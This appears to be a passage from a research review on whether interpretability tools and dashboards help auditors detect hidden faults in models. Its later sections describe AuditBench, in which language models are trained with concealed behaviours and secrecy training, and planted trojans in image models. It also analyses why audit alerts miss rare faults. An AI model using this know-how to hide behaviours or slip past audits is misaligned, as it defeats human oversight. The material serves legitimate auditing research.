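Intensive-care doctors also have to find faults in a system that produces more readings than anyone can follow. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* (Lin, Trbovich and colleagues, 2019) reviews 20 studies of displays that bring a patient's data together. In one, a 2011 experiment, 20 doctors were told that patients were bleeding, then searched their records and answered clinical questions. Each doctor reviewed four patients with a standard electronic record and four with a new interface that put the most valuable data first and grouped it by body system.

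| Median | Standard record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Workload score, as doctors rated it | 58 | 38.8 |
| Time for the first patient | 145 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Time for the fourth patient | 112 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |

With a tenth of the data, the doctors were faster and made fewer errors. The 102 items were still individual data points, so this is evidence for filtering data, not for replacing readings with a score. The filtering also depended on the designers knowing what intensive-care doctors need, and bleeding is a familiar emergency, unlike a hidden behaviour in a language model. The experiment can't show whether reducing the data or rearranging it helped, because the interface did both.

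In the review, new displays improved the accuracy of decisions in eight of the eleven studies that measured it, though Lin and colleagues suspect publication bias. The three exceptions all condensed the data. Two tested computer-written summaries against charts, and the third turned readings from a ventilator and other equipment into a picture that kept nurses from getting at the finer data. Four other picture-based displays did improve accuracy, so condensing data isn't harmful in itself.

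How much a display helps also depends on the problem it shows. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* (2020), a review of patient monitors, found that graphical displays usually helped in some test scenarios but not others. Only three studies found an improvement in every scenario.

Electronic health records offer a closer parallel to the auditor's worst problem, a fault that the screen does not bring to their attention. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload* (2019), physicians handling test results scored 68% with a standard record and 98% with an improved one. Most of the difference came from patients who had missed a follow-up appointment. Physicians using the standard record handled these patients' critical results properly only 37% of the time. Yet they took about as long as the other group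 (238 seconds against 236) and did not report a significantly different workload, so they could not have told from either measure that they were missing something.

Simulations like these do not settle whether dashboards make hospitals safer. *Clinical and economic impact of digital dashboards on hospital inpatient care* (Coiera, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 studies, most of which compared a hospital before and after it introduced a dashboard. Costs and lengths of stay usually fell, but the results on safety were mixed. Of 20 results on deaths, 5 showed a decrease and 15 no significant change. Of 21 results on harms to patients, 6 showed an increase, 4 a decrease and 11 no change. Some of the studies were too small to detect a change in deaths, and some hospitals reorganised their staff when they introduced the dashboard. The gains in speed and accuracy seen in experiments may well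 be real, but they have not clearly made patients safer.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a display of this kind that works with an open language model, Llama 2 Chat 13B. TalkTuner shows what the chatbot's activations suggest about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

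To train the probes, the researchers had language models role-play thousands of conversations with users whose age, gender and other attributes were known. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a separate probe for each category, such as "older adult", on the 5,120 activations at the sentence's last token. The dashboard reduces these activations to one short line per attribute, which gives only the highest-scoring category and a percentage, such as "adult, 85%". Users can click to see the other categories.

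On synthetic conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. With real people, the dashboard averaged 78% accuracy after six turns. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

Sometimes the probe correctly read a model that was wrong about the user. For example, one man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot represented him as female. An auditor cares whether the reading matches the model's representation of the user. This is harder to check than whether it matches the actual user, because there are no true age and gender labels for the model's activations.

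Nineteen people tried the system, 16 of them students or researchers. They asked for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, using a plain chat window, then the dashboard, and also a version with controls that let them set an attribute by steering the model. Nearly half found biased answers, many by changing an attribute and comparing the replies. One participant had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut it to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

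The researchers had not expected the shortened trip, so the dashboard did help people find something new. But the study didn't plant biases and count how many went unnoticed, so we don't know what share people would find. It also didn't test whether people would have found the same biases by typing "I don't have much money". Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard had described them correctly. That is reasonable for a user, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a display is right about deception because it is right about the user's age.

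Sharkey and colleagues suggest that such a dashboard could also warn users when safety-relevant features become active. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a similar display with 80 people, who wrote instructions for emotional support chatbots. Before chatting, one group saw a circular chart of predicted traits, including empathy, sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) and hallucination (making things up). Hovering over a trait opened a box with its description and percentage. The researchers computed each score by measuring how far the activations at the end of the instructions pointed along a direction for that trait.

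People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more but did not revise its instructions more often. Some of that trust may have been misplaced. When the researchers wrote test instructions asking for different levels of a trait, the requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. The box showed all of these scores as percentages, without marking the hallucination score as weaker.

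*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces to model internals. Only three are for the general public: TalkTuner, the trait chart, and a later version of that chart that updates during the conversation. The paper also sketches a layered tool for auditing AI in hiring, which nobody has built yet. A reviewer would select a sentence such as "limited leadership potential", see the parts of the résumé and the features behind it, and then compare two résumés that differ in a single detail. The tool would record each test and alternative explanations.

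### Starting simple

Huang and colleagues recommend *progressive disclosure*, showing a simple version first and adding detail as the user needs it. Springer and Whittaker (2018) reached a similar idea in *Progressive Disclosure* after two user studies. In the first, people expected a system to perform better if it gave them running feedback, but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the feedback distracted them and undermined the simple rules they had formed about how the system worked. After the second study, Springer and Whittaker suggested that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, with potential errors hidden while they form working rules.

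That might suit a consumer product, but an auditor's job is to find the errors. An auditor could start with less detail and still see how reliable the summary is, for instance from a short note beside the score that the probe missed 40% of planted faults. Springer and Whittaker did not test a display like that, and their users were not looking for faults.

### From an alert to a steering test

The earlier example of a model that gives bad medical advice only to one insurance company's patients can show where a layered audit screen goes wrong. Suppose the model plays down symptoms when a patient mentions the company, it gives 10,000 replies a day, and its auditor has a screen with four layers. All the figures are invented.

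The top layer counts the replies that a probe flags for playing down symptoms. A count is safer than an average, which could hide a fault this rare. The probe flags 1% of sound replies, so a day without the fault produces about 100 flags, with a standard deviation of about 10. The designers set the alert to go off above 130. On a typical day, 40 of the insurer's patients write in. The probe has a hit rate of 60%, so it flags 24 of the replies to them, bringing the count to about 124. On most days the alert doesn't go off, so the auditor has no reason to open the other layers.

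A fault present from the start would be worse, because the designers would have measured 124 flags on an ordinary day, taken that as normal and set the alert at about 155.

Suppose the original setting is in use and 60 of the insurer's patients write in one day. The count reaches 135, the alert goes off, and the auditor opens the second layer, a list of the flagged replies. Only 36 of them are faulty, and another 24 faulty replies scored too low to appear. If the list puts the highest scores first, it may begin with sound replies that tell people with colds not to worry. An auditor who reads the first 20 could decide the alert was a false alarm and close the case.

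An auditor who carries on reaches the third layer, which compares the features active in flagged replies with those active in the rest. Suppose that the SAE has a feature for the insurer's name, active in every conversation that mentions the company and in no others, and one for reassuring phrases:

| Feature | Flagged replies | Other replies | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring phrases | 90% | 10% | 80 points | 9 |
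| Insurer's name | 27% | 0.24% | 26 points | about 110 |

The reassurance feature comes first if the screen ranks features by difference, and the insurer feature comes first if it ranks them by ratio. The reassurance feature may reflect the probe more than the fault. The probe selected these replies, so anything it responds to will be common among them, even on a day when every reply is sound. The insurer feature might have a misleading label, or might not exist in a different SAE.

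In the fourth layer, the auditor suppresses the insurer's feature and has the model answer the 36 messages again. If the new replies take the symptoms more seriously, the feature may have been responsible, but replies can also vary between runs, and Huang and colleagues note that steering can have side effects on unrelated behaviour. The auditor therefore needs to run the same messages without steering, and again with an equally strong change to an unrelated feature.

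If nothing changes, the insurer could still be the cause, because a feature that detects a concept well may be poor at changing what the model does with it. Chen and colleagues found that the probes best at reading a user's attributes were not the best for steering. Steering with them changed the answers as intended on 80% to 93% of test questions, compared with 93% to 100% for probes trained separately for control. A simpler test is to replace the insurer's name in the patients' messages and compare the replies. This requires no access to the model's internals, although without the feature the auditor might not have known which word to change.

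The errors add up across the layers. Suppose that, over some period, the alert has a 50% chance of going off. The auditor then has an 80% chance of recognising the faulty replies, a 70% chance of picking the right feature and an 80% chance of reading the steering test correctly. The chance of getting all the way through is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22

Making the last three steps perfect would raise this only to 50%, because they all depend on the alert. The auditor could get around this by opening 50 replies at random every day, whether or not there is an alert. With 40 faulty replies among 10,000, each day's sample has an 18% chance of including at least one, and over five days the chance rises to about 63%. The auditor would still have to notice that a calm, well-written reply was wrong for that patient, and a single reply would give little reason to suspect the insurer.

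## Do practitioners find faults when they can inspect a model's parts?

The imagined audit of the medical assistant ended with a steering test, in which the auditor suppressed one feature and checked whether the model's answers changed. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers run tests like this on real models. Only one of the eight had steered a model before.

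They worked with two versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches each of several written labels. An SAE split CLIP's representation of the picture into features, and a web tool called SemanticLens listed them in a table, with a description and example images for each. (Labarta and colleagues call the features "components", but this is a unit-level view.) The table ranked features by *attribution*, an estimate of how much each one contributed to the score for a label. If a is the feature's reading and y is the score,

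attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

The second factor is how steeply the score rises as the reading goes up. In one of the paper's examples, a feature labelled "woman" has a reading of 3.3 and an attribution of 7.1. If the score rises in a straight line with the reading, switching that feature off should lower the score by 7.1. But the line may bend, so the attribution is only a prediction, and users can check it with a slider, m, that runs from −1 to 1:

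new reading = a × (1 + m)

Setting the slider to −1 turns a feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles the feature's reading. The slider can't switch on an inactive feature, because it only multiplies the reading, which is zero. The tool therefore could not have tested whether activating the air-travel features, which were inactive for the coughing patient, would change the advice.

### Two faults in an image model

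Each session lasted about 40 minutes and had two tasks. In the first, words in a picture overrode what the picture showed. For example, the model gave "zebra" 72% for a picture that should have been labelled "banana". In the second, swapping a man for a woman moved the model's guess about the person's job towards lower-status professions. In both tasks, participants started with the feature table alone. The researchers turned on the sliders once participants had begun to form hypotheses or had stopped making progress.

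| | Misleading text | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the responsible feature | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction by steering | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of steering attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With the table alone, all eight looked for features that seemed to go with the wrong answer. With the sliders, all eight tested at least one idea by changing a feature and watching the prediction. Their stated reasons for trusting the tool also changed. At first, two people expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. Later, six said they trusted what they had seen the model do. Five also pointed out, unprompted, that their tests had limits. One wondered whether changing one feature might affect others.

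Three of the 16 corrections came from people who had not identified the responsible feature. One had not recognised that text was the problem, and fixed the prediction on the fourth attempt by trying different sliders. Another increased the strength of features related to bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin".

A corrected prediction is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the cause. Turning up a banana feature makes the model more likely to answer "banana" whether text, poor lighting or something else misled it. Switching off a suspect feature is a better test, and seven of the eight did this. Labarta and colleagues suspect the table encouraged it by putting the features behind the wrong answer at the top.

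Seven people valued the example images, while four found the written descriptions confusing. Only one understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one compared it to further training. This misunderstanding could matter in an audit, because an auditor who thinks the slider changed the weights may expect the correction to apply to other pictures too.

### What a comparison group would have added

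Everyone used the table before the sliders, so people may have reasoned better later because they had spent more time with the tool, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. The gender task also always came second, which may be why it took fewer attempts. The results give one mark per task rather than per phase, so they don't show how many people had recognised each fault before they could steer.

A larger gap is that nobody attempted the tasks without seeing the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, defines the usefulness of an explanation for debugging as a difference:

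usefulness = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

The same subtraction works for recognising a fault. For the misleading text, the first term is 7/8. The second is unknown but could be nearly as high, because participants saw the correct label beside each picture, so they knew when the model was wrong, and the misleading word was visible in the picture. They could have tested their suspicion without access to the model's internals by covering the word and running the model again. One participant asked for a problem they could not have worked out on their own.

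Even a comparison might have been inconclusive with only eight people per group. If four of eight people in a control group had recognised the misleading text, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 28% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Even eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

A stronger study would use faults that people can't see in the picture and give three groups the same amount of time. The first group could edit the pictures, the second could also use the feature table, and the third would have both of these plus the sliders. Labarta and colleagues do show that practitioners can learn to test ideas with a unit-level view in well under an hour, at least when diagnosing an answer they already know is wrong.

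### Can people tell what a single unit responds to?

The participants relied on example images to work out what a feature represented. Researchers had already tested how well this works for image models' individual units rather than SAE features.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely did, then asked them which of two new photos would activate it strongly. People were right 92% of the time when the examples were photos and 82% when they were synthetic images designed to activate the unit as strongly as possible, compared with 50% for guessing. The photos were only meant as a baseline for the synthetic images, which were a popular research tool.

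Experts did no better than other people, so experience with neural networks may not help much with this part of an auditor's job. Seeing more examples gave people more detail about a unit and made them better at predicting its behaviour. With a single example, accuracy was 73% for photos and 65% for synthetic images.

But the test used the easiest photos, the ones with the highest and lowest activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated it in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), with 767 units from nine models and more than 1,900 people. With photos as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, as you would expect if they knew the answer 60% of the time and guessed the rest. Newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

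The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models. They took the strongly activating photo from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, and chose the other photo in a similar way. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photos, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that people had understood well in the easier version weren't always easy to understand in the harder one. Example images therefore show what a unit does at its peak activation, but an auditor will often see it at more ordinary levels. An SAE display that illustrates each feature with its strongest examples probably has the same weakness.

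Predicting the effect of a change is harder still. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) asked people how covering part of a picture would change a unit's activation. Participants were right 68% of the time with synthetic example images and 60% with no examples. This is a reason to let auditors run interventions themselves, as SemanticLens does, rather than expect them to predict the outcome from examples.

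People also can't check every unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing all 2,293,760 MLP neurons in Llama 3.3 70B would cost about $8.2 million. The three researchers released their data to help others develop automated measures that agree with human judgements.

### Students with maps, graphs and written explanations

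Larger parts could be easier to understand than single units. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, tested three displays of an open language model, OLMo-2, on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Each student spent about an hour with the tool. For the prompt "The capital of France is", its three pages would show:

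- **A token heatmap.** Colours show how strongly each word of the prompt influenced the output, and "France" stands out. This describes the input and not the model's parts, so it doesn't fit any of the three levels.
- **A function-vector map.** This is an aggregate view. The tool averages the model's last-layer activations over several example prompts for each kind of task, then shows which tasks the new prompt most resembles. Here "country capitals" scores highly.
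- **A circuit graph.** This is a component-level view that follows the computation through the layers, from features for country-related terms to features for geographical knowledge.

On every page, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, explains the display in plain language. The tool then checks those explanations claim by claim:

| Page | What students thought | Claims that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
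| Token heatmap | Lowest ratings overall; median of 3 out of 5 for the heatmap's ease of use | 181 of 204 (89%) |
| Function-vector map | Higher ratings; median of 5 for the clarity of the 3D map | 150 of 155 (97%) |
| Circuit graph | Higher ratings, but the main graph often overwhelmed students | 297 of 308 (96%) |

On the circuit page, students praised a smaller view that showed only the connections of one chosen feature. This suggests they struggled with how much the main graph showed at once, rather than with circuits themselves. But these are only preferences, which can differ from performance.

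Students also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Eidt and Feldhus report the scores by experience, not by page. Novices averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. Experience did not correlate significantly with score (ρ = 0.30, p = 0.23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the tool lowered barriers for beginners.

The evidence for that is weak. Almost all the students got almost everything right, so the questions can't separate those who understood a display well from those who understood it slightly. With 18 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The study also had no comparison group without the written explanations, and students often relied on the researcher in the room for context, so the explanations may not be what helped them.

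The automated checks are useful but partly circular. Qwen first lists the factual claims in its explanation. A program then compares numerical claims, such as which layer had the highest activation, with the underlying data, while Qwen assesses whether more abstract claims are plausible. Eidt and Feldhus try to limit the circularity with fixed rules, but in one of their examples the explanation includes the claim that high activations suggest the model is confident in its answer. Qwen marks this as verified because late layers generally combine information to produce the output. This general fact about late layers isn't evidence of how confident the model was, so an auditor shouldn't treat a 96% pass rate as meaning that 96% of the claims are true.

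A separate test supports the circuit page better. Removing the features and paths that the tool had identified changed the model's output probabilities much more than removing random ones.

Eidt and Feldhus measured whether students understood the displays, but did not measure whether they could find faults. A student might correctly identify the most active feature in layer 21 without noticing that it should not be active.

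### Fifteen people and forty groups of errors

Another approach is to summarise where the model fails, without showing its parts. A *slice* is a group of inputs on which a model makes many errors, ideally with something in common, such as photos of stop signs in snow. Several algorithms can find slices automatically.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a model to detect objects in photos, then used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to produce 20 slices each. As a baseline, they made another 20 groups by picking the model's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students saw 12 groups each, with up to 20 photos per group, and described the kind of photo they thought the model did badly on.

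Unlike many earlier studies, this one checked whether the descriptions were correct. The researchers looked for new photos that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions | Photos that fitted the description, out of 20 |
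|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, but it was large, and this study had the comparison group that the SemanticLens interviews lacked. Grouping errors well can help people find where a model fails.

Inspecting a model's parts can also mislead practitioners. Descriptions that fitted more of the photos were no more likely to be correct. Even those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct only 60% of the time, about the same as for the two algorithms overall.

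The way the algorithms choose photos can explain this. Suppose a model misses 20% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind a fence. Among 100 photos of giraffes behind fences, it will miss about 20, and an algorithm that looks for similar errors may put exactly those 20 in a slice. Someone who saw only those 20 would wrongly conclude that fences confuse the model. They would need to see the other 80 to find out that it does just as well with fences as without. The same could happen with a list of replies that a probe has flagged.

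Students also often disagreed about what a slice showed. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms and all different for 30%. An audit could use these differences by having several people write explanations independently and testing each one on new cases.

The accuracy figures leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photos for each. Some of these descriptions may have been about rare situations, where a hidden fault is most likely to escape notice, so the study provides less evidence about such faults.

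*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that combines slices with a unit-level view. It lists the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of a text classifier and gives an error rate for each. This could help an auditor find the parts of a model involved in its mistakes, but when many features are checked, some will look suspicious by luck. If a model is wrong on 10% of articles, about 43 of every 1,000 features that are each active on 20 articles will be active on at least five misclassified ones by chance.

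### When a chart makes a fault look reasonable

People sometimes see a sign of a fault and explain it away. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts of how age, education and other inputs affected its predictions. The charts came from one of two widely used tools. Six participants had a model made of a separate curve for each input, which the charts could show directly. The other five had a more complex model and SHAP, a method that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

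The researchers had built in six problems that data scientists often encounter, and asked participants a question related to each. They counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or said that more testing was needed. Even so, participants found only about two and a half of the six on average.

The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This produced a spike at 38 in the charts, but only four of the 11 participants were suspicious. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that federal employees appeared under three names. Yet on average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

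In a follow-up survey, 197 data scientists saw the same models. For about half of them, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, so the charts did influence them. But they rated it as no less ready for deployment, and few people in either group expressed suspicion. About two thirds of all respondents thought the model was ready. About half misunderstood what the scores on the charts meant, and at most 6% could explain them accurately.

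People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Expertise may help with judging a model, even though it made no difference when people predicted what single units respond to. The charts showed inputs, not neurons or SAE features. The study also had no comparison group without charts, so it can't establish whether they helped more than they harmed. It does show that an auditor can see evidence of a fault and invent a reason for it.

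### A fault that nobody has mentioned

Participants in the income study got questions that pointed towards the problems. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens without such a hint. They trained some image models to rely on a cue unrelated to the task, such as a small tag in the picture. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged whether to deploy models that recognised dog breeds. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible misleading cues.

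People saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. A heatmap marked the pixels that mattered. Concept scores showed how much the prediction depended on concepts that someone had chosen in advance. The third kind showed the training images that had most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy):

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
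|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the rating of the faulty models from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. This helped somewhat, but people rejected a faulty model only when they had concept scores and had also received a warning.

The concept scores are an aggregate view, and they share the main limitation of probes: someone has to think of the right concept first. When there was no warning, training images lowered the ratings of sound and faulty models equally, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart.

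Heatmaps have a different problem, in that a brightly marked tag is very weak evidence that the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues measured this separately by comparing each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, where a similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. The similarity was 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, for dog models that relied on the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that ignored it. To find out whether a model uses the tag, an auditor would have to remove it and see whether the answer changes.

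### Looking for planted trojans

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most audit-like of these experiments in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They trained an image model to contain 12 *trojans*, hidden rules that make it give a particular wrong answer when an image contains a trigger. For instance, it labelled pictures with a smiley-face sticker as bullfrogs and sometimes labelled pictures of forks as cicadas.

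Nine methods then generated or selected pictures intended to reveal each trigger, and 1,000 people tried to identify it from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method raised people's accuracy above 50%. Some triggers changed the style of the whole picture, such as by giving it a wood-grain texture, and no method worked for those.

The researchers compared two levels of detail. They made ten pictures for the output neuron of the wrong answer, such as "bullfrog", and ten for the ten neurons in the layer just before it that raised the output neuron's activation the most. They used the same techniques for both sets. People did better with the pictures for the output neuron.

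Both neurons are single units, but the output neuron combines everything the model has computed about one answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually affects a pattern of several inner neurons, so no single one represents it well, and that showing ten of them adds irrelevant details. This is close to a fair test of granularity, and the more detailed view did worse. But SAEs are meant to separate such mixed patterns into features, so the result may not apply to them. Combining the pictures from all nine methods gave the best results, although not by a statistically significant margin.

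The task was easier than a real audit because the methods started from the wrong answer that the trojan produced, and people could choose the trigger from a list. An auditor usually has neither the wrong answer nor such a list. Casper and colleagues also note that trojans tend to be stronger than natural faults, so they may be easier to find.

The benchmark became a competition, and the winning methods set a new record. But Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that it was still challenging to help people diagnose trojans reliably. More recent work has moved on to language models with hidden behaviours, and AI agents often do the searching.

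None of these studies gave people the same fault at all three levels of detail, so their results can't be ranked against one another:

| Study | Level shown | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labarta and colleagues | Unit-level: SAE features | 8 practitioners | Diagnose and correct two visible faults | 7 and 8 recognised them; all corrected both |
| Borowski and colleagues | Unit-level: example images | 33 experts and non-experts | Predict what activates a unit | 92% with photos, 82% with synthetic images |
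| Eidt and Feldhus | Component-level and aggregate, plus a token heatmap | 18 students | Answer questions about the displays | 95% to 100%; no search for faults |
| Johnson and colleagues | Aggregate: groups of errors | 15 students | Describe where a model fails | 73% and 49% correct, against 35% with random errors |
| Kaur and colleagues | Charts of inputs | 11 data scientists | Notice six planted problems | About 2.5 found on average |
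| Adebayo and colleagues | Heatmaps, concept scores or training images | 200 people | Judge whether to deploy a model | Rejected faulty models only with a warning and concept scores |
| Casper and colleagues | Unit-level: inner or output neurons, among other methods | 1,000 people | Pick a trojan's trigger from eight options | No method above 50%; output neuron better than inner ones |

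## Which internal evidence helps to uncover hidden behaviour in language models?

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a language model to have a secret behaviour, much as Casper and colleagues planted trojans in an image model. A second team tries to identify the behaviour with whatever tools the rules allow, and the first team checks the answer. People can play only once per model, because afterwards they know the secret. An auditing agent can start each run with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the game hundreds of times and change only the tools.

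### Fifty-six models with a secret

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that respond as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

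The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of hiding it. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators discover the behaviour in PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, transcript-trained models admitted to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on 51%. The researchers therefore added secrecy training. In the basic version, the model learns to imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour. The stronger version also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

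The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the behaviour. Each setting was tested in 896 runs, 16 per model.

The score is a lenient hit rate, since one correct guess in ten counts as a success. There is no matching false-alarm rate because every target had a planted behaviour.

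### What the thirteen settings found

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Three of the black-box tools let it write the first words of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's side of a conversation (user sampling), or have the target continue plain text outside a conversation (text completion). The agent did no better with any of these tools, succeeding in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs.

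The same three methods did far better when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results. Success rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user sampling and 58.0% for text completion. Access to the target was unchanged, so the improvement came from using that access more thoroughly.

There were five white-box tools. One listed active SAE features, which is a unit-level view. Another, the *logit lens*, takes activations from a middle layer and shows which words the model would predict if the computation stopped there. *Activation oracles* are models that write activation descriptions. The other two steered the target, either towards honesty or towards the kind of reply that prefilling produces. How much they helped depended on the target:

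| How the target learned the behaviour | Secrecy training | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Basic | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Basic | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The first row describes the easiest targets and the last row the hardest, where no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. The averages also combine tools with very different results. On the easiest targets, honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four white-box tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and prefill steering contributed most to that average, since SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

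These results don't compare internal and external evidence on equal terms, because the SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools gave the same output in every run, computed in advance from 50 general questions about the model's goals and behaviour. The agent couldn't run them on its own prompts. If a behaviour appears only when the user works for Anthropic, its features may never become active on such general questions. No white-box tool helped with that behaviour, while user sampling with a helper found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one (both with basic secrecy training). With user sampling, the target itself wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

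AuditBench doesn't rank the three levels of detail either. None of its white-box tools gave the agent a probe score or a circuit.

Later work has found the same split between types of target model. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a white-box method that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and keeps only the strongest direction of change. The method improved substantially on the baseline for document-trained models but stayed near it for transcript-trained ones. A black-box method that compares the two models' word probabilities did equally well. The weak result on transcript-trained models is discouraging for finding accidental faults, because a company's model will rarely have been trained on thousands of documents describing its own fault.

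Some models may also not clearly show the behaviour planted in them. Sheshadri and colleagues released a second set of models based on the smaller Qwen3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these and found that only 7 clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. The results above come from the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did in the makers' own tests.

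### One success for SAE features

The best evidence for a unit-level view comes from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The listed features included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the model's bias became clear.

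Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.5% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the researchers picked this case out of 56 models, and this model was one of 12 they had used to develop their tools. The SAE features gave a real lead, but SAEs were the weakest of the tools reported for this model. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15.

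Even this list had been heavily filtered. The tool recorded the 50 most active features at every token of the 50 prompts, which would make 100,000 readings if each prompt had 40 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed features about syntax and other low-level matters. It then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the tool dropped every token that scored below 0.4. Sheshadri and colleagues say that raw white-box outputs were too long and noisy for agents to use directly.

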